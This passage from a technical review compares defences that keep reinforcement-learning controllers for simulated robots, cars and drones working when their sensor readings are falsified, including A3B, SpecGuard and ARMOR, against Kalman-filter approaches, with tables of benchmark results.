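A second version, A3B, also checks whether the attacker had a more harmful alternative. It lowers the probability of a candidate true state s if, in that state, a different false report would have changed the action far more than the received report sₒ does.

The table gives average scores from 2024 for four simulated robots. The gradient attack had a limit of 0.1. The trained attacker practised against each finished policy for 500 episodes.

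| Robot | Standard: clean | Standard: gradient attack | Standard: trained attacker | A3B: clean | A3B: gradient attack | A3B: trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4,128 | 128 | 167 | 3,766 | 3,465 | 2,580 |
| Walker | 5,002 | 730 | 427 | 5,341 | 5,292 | 4,931 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,794 | −27 | −388 | 5,538 | 5,110 | 4,478 |
| Ant | 5,620 | 1,844 | −121 | 5,580 | 4,418 | 3,205 |

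A3B lowered scores on clean data by at most 9%. On a simulated highway, a standard policy's score fell from 24.8 to 15.2 under the gradient attack, while A3B's fell only from 23.8 to 22.6. A competing method, Protected, did better than A3B against the trained attacker on three of the four robots, but it needs up to 800 complete runs against the attacker to adapt, which would mean too many crashes for a car.

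The main version of A3B uses only the current reading, whereas a Kalman filter also uses information from earlier ones. Belaire and colleagues also describe a version of A3B with memory, which takes more computation.

### Early observers trained against an attacker

Two studies from 2018 kept a separate estimator but trained it against an attacker. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Observer Design in Autonomous Systems under Cyber Attacks*, Gupta and Yang (2018) held the policy for a pendulum balanced on a cart fixed and trained a network to correct its readings. A second network learned to falsify the sine of the pendulum's angle. It could change the sine by at most two, four or eight times its normal standard deviation, or about 0.9, 1.8 or 3.6 degrees.

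The trained observer usually restored the reward to nearly its maximum when the attacker could make only small changes to the readings, but it failed when the attacker could make large ones. It used one set of readings at a time, which included the sine and cosine of the angle. Past readings would probably have helped more than the cosine, which barely changes near the upright position and is the same for a lean to either side.

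Gupta and Yang argue that a Kalman filter needs an accurate model of the system, which is hard to derive for a humanoid robot or a car, but they did not test a Kalman filter themselves. They cite work by Napolitano and colleagues (1998) on flight control, which found that neural networks handled sensor failures better than Kalman filters when the filter's model did not match the system.

Ferdowsi, Challita and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Security and Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, trained the weights that a car gives to its sensors. The car estimates the speed of the car in front by taking a weighted average of readings from a camera, a radar, a radio message from that car and a roadside sensor. An attacker can shift the reading from sensor k by at most τₖ. The attacker learns to push the distance between the cars away from its safe value, and the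 car learns weights that keep it at that value. In simulation, training made the distance less sensitive to the attack.

The sensor weights that work best against noise can work poorly against an attacker. Suppose four sensors each have a noise variance of 1, and the attacker can shift three of them by 1 unit and the fourth by 5. A Kalman filter that knows only the variances would weight the sensors equally, giving an estimate with a noise variance of 0.25 that the attacker could shift by 2 units. Dropping the fourth sensor raises the noise variance to 0.33 but halves the largest shift to 1 unit. A designer who knows how far the attacker can shift each sensor can make that choice without any training.

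### SpecGuard

Vehicle studies usually assume a large error in one sensor instead of a small error in all of them. Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024), in *SpecGuard*, combine state estimation with a policy trained under attack. The system takes over when a separate detector raises an alarm:

1. A diagnosis program identifies the corrupted sensor.
2. State reconstruction recomputes the affected parts of the state from trusted readings stored before the attack and a fitted model of the vehicle. The parts that come from other sensors stay as they are.
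3. A recovery policy flies or drives the vehicle until the alarm stops.

The policy learns to obey mission rules, such as keeping at least 5 metres from obstacles and staying inside a permitted area. The reward falls gradually as the vehicle gets closer to breaking a rule, so the policy can correct its course early. In a second phase of training, an attacker learns which sensor to corrupt, when and by how much. State reconstruction makes this phase practical because it leaves the policy with only small errors to handle, rather than a position that is 50 metres off.

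Dash and colleagues counted a recovery as successful if the vehicle finished its mission within 5 metres of the target. In simulation, SpecGuard succeeded in 92.1% of missions with obvious attacks on a single sensor and in 90.4% with stealthy ones. Five earlier recovery methods, including the software sensors of Choi and colleagues, succeeded in 37.5% to 46% of missions under obvious attacks and 17% to 43% under stealthy ones. SpecGuard had no collisions under obvious attacks, even in failed missions. In two of those failures, it stopped 7 and 8 metres from the target because of nearby obstacles.

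SpecGuard's state reconstruction comes from DeLorean, one of the five earlier methods. DeLorean succeeded in about 46% of missions with obvious attacks, so reconstruction alone was not enough, and the trained policy probably accounts for much of the improvement.

SpecGuard also succeeded in 18 of 20 missions on a real drone and in all 20 on a real rover. The researchers added the false values in software. SpecGuard used about 15% more processor time on the drone.

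This study includes a rare direct comparison with ordinary sensor fusion. In ten simulated missions with attacks on satellite positioning and gyroscopes, Dash and colleagues measured the mean squared error of three estimates:

| Method | Position error | Attitude error |
|---|---|---|
| PX4 sensor fusion | 18.91 | 8.67 |
| Denoising network | 10.33 | 4.62 |
| State reconstruction | 3.25 | 1.28 |

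PX4's sensor fusion is based on an extended Kalman filter, whose typical position error was about 2.4 times that of state reconstruction. But reconstruction had an alarm and a diagnosis of the bad sensor, which PX4's filter did not. A Kalman filter with the same help could skip the corrupted readings and rely on its own predictions and the other sensors, which is close to what state reconstruction does. The table is therefore better evidence for excluding the bad sensor than for replacing the filter.

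### ARMOR

SpecGuard depends on its alarm. ARMOR, which Dash and colleagues released in June 2025, has no separate detector and works all the time. Its training has two stages:

1. A "teacher" network receives the drone's state together with facts that only a simulator can provide, such as which sensor is under attack, by how much and for how long. It compresses these into 20 numbers with a variance for each, and the policy learns to fly using them.
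2. A "student" network receives only the last 200 steps of the drone's sensor-based state. It learns to produce the same numbers as the teacher, and to make the policy choose the same actions.

Only the student and the policy run on the drone. Like a filter, the student turns a history of readings into an estimate with an uncertainty, but its internal state has no physical meaning. The same is true of the Kalman filter layers described earlier, though their training does not include attacks.

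Dash and colleagues compared ARMOR with two other methods on a simulated quadcopter. One, robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), trains a policy against an attacker that also learns. The other, a hybrid method, switches between a learned policy and a conventional stabilising controller. The table shows the percentage of missions that ended within 5 metres of the target.

| Sensor attacked | Hybrid | RARL | ARMOR |
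|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | 40 | 82 | 87 |
| Gyroscope | 32 | 78 | 83 |
| Accelerometer | 30 | 80 | 83 |
| Magnetometer | 62 | 92 | 94 |
| Optical flow | 46 | 83 | 90 |

ARMOR beat adversarial training by only a few points here, though it needed about half as many training steps. The difference was larger under stealthy attacks that slowly increased the offset in satellite positioning. ARMOR succeeded in 81% of these missions without a crash, while RARL succeeded in 63% and crashed in 18%.

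ARMOR outperformed RARL most on attacks that were missing from the training. After training only on false satellite positions, ARMOR succeeded in 60% of missions with a gyroscope attack, and RARL in none. After training only on gyroscope attacks, ARMOR succeeded in 70% of missions with false satellite positions, and RARL in 5%. These results strongly favour estimating the state over relying on a policy trained against particular attacks. However, ARMOR still failed in 30% to 40% of these missions, and it did worse when two sensors were corrupted at once.

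A policy without an encoder crashed on every mission under the two attacks that Dash and colleagues examined closely. They did not test a policy with a Kalman filter, and all the results come from one simulated drone.

### How the approaches compare

The next table summarises the tests. The clean-data column shows the change in reward relative to a standard policy, unless it says otherwise.

| Approach | Model needed while running | Attacks tested | Effect on clean data | Tested on images | Attacker adapted to the defence |
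|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised policy | No | Up to 0.075 on every component, or 1/255 per pixel | 6% to 26% higher on three robots | Yes | Yes |
| Detector and denoiser | No | Up to 0.15 on every component | Up to 9% lower | No | Yes, but weakly |
| Diffusion and worst-case choice | No | Up to 15/255 per pixel | 1% to 15% lower | Yes | Yes, with a trained attacker |
| A3B | No | 0.1 to 0.15 on every component | 9% lower to 7% higher on four robots | Yes | Yes, with a trained attacker |
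| SpecGuard | Yes, fitted to data | One sensor, satellite position off by up to 50 m | No rule violations | No | No, set patterns |
| ARMOR | No | One or two sensors, satellite position off by up to 20 m | About the same | No | No, set patterns |

The learned methods don't need a written model, but most of them need a simulator or many safe training runs. A simulator is a model of the dynamics, and an error in it can affect the policy just as an error in F or Q affects a Kalman filter. An engineer with an accurate simulator can usually build a filter from it. The learned methods have a clearer advantage with images, because no one can write down how each pixel depends on the state. With images, a Kalman filter can only process the output of a detector, as it did on the interception drone.

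The two groups of attacks hardly overlap. In the robot and game tests, the attacker makes small changes to everything at once, so there is no uncorrupted sensor to check the others against. A penalty on changes in the action suits this case. In the vehicle tests, one sensor is badly wrong and the others are fine. A smooth policy is little help when the position is off by 20 metres, and the controller needs to find and replace the bad value. Good results against one group are therefore weak evidence that a defence will work against the other.

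The robot and game studies described here and the ARMOR study did not use a Kalman filter as a baseline. SpecGuard's comparison measured estimation error but not whether a policy could fly safely on the filter's estimates. A fair test would give a robust Kalman filter and a learned denoiser the same readings and the same alarms, and train a policy on the output of each. The attacker would also have to train against each complete system, because an attack designed for the policy alone may be much less effective after filtering.

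Such a test could also include a combination that Xiong and colleagues have already tried with their denoiser. They treated the denoiser and the policy as one network and trained the denoiser so that an attack on its input changed the final action as little as possible. The same training would work with a Kalman filter, because its equations are differentiable. It could adjust Q, R and the policy together to resist attacks on the sensor readings instead of attacks on the estimate.
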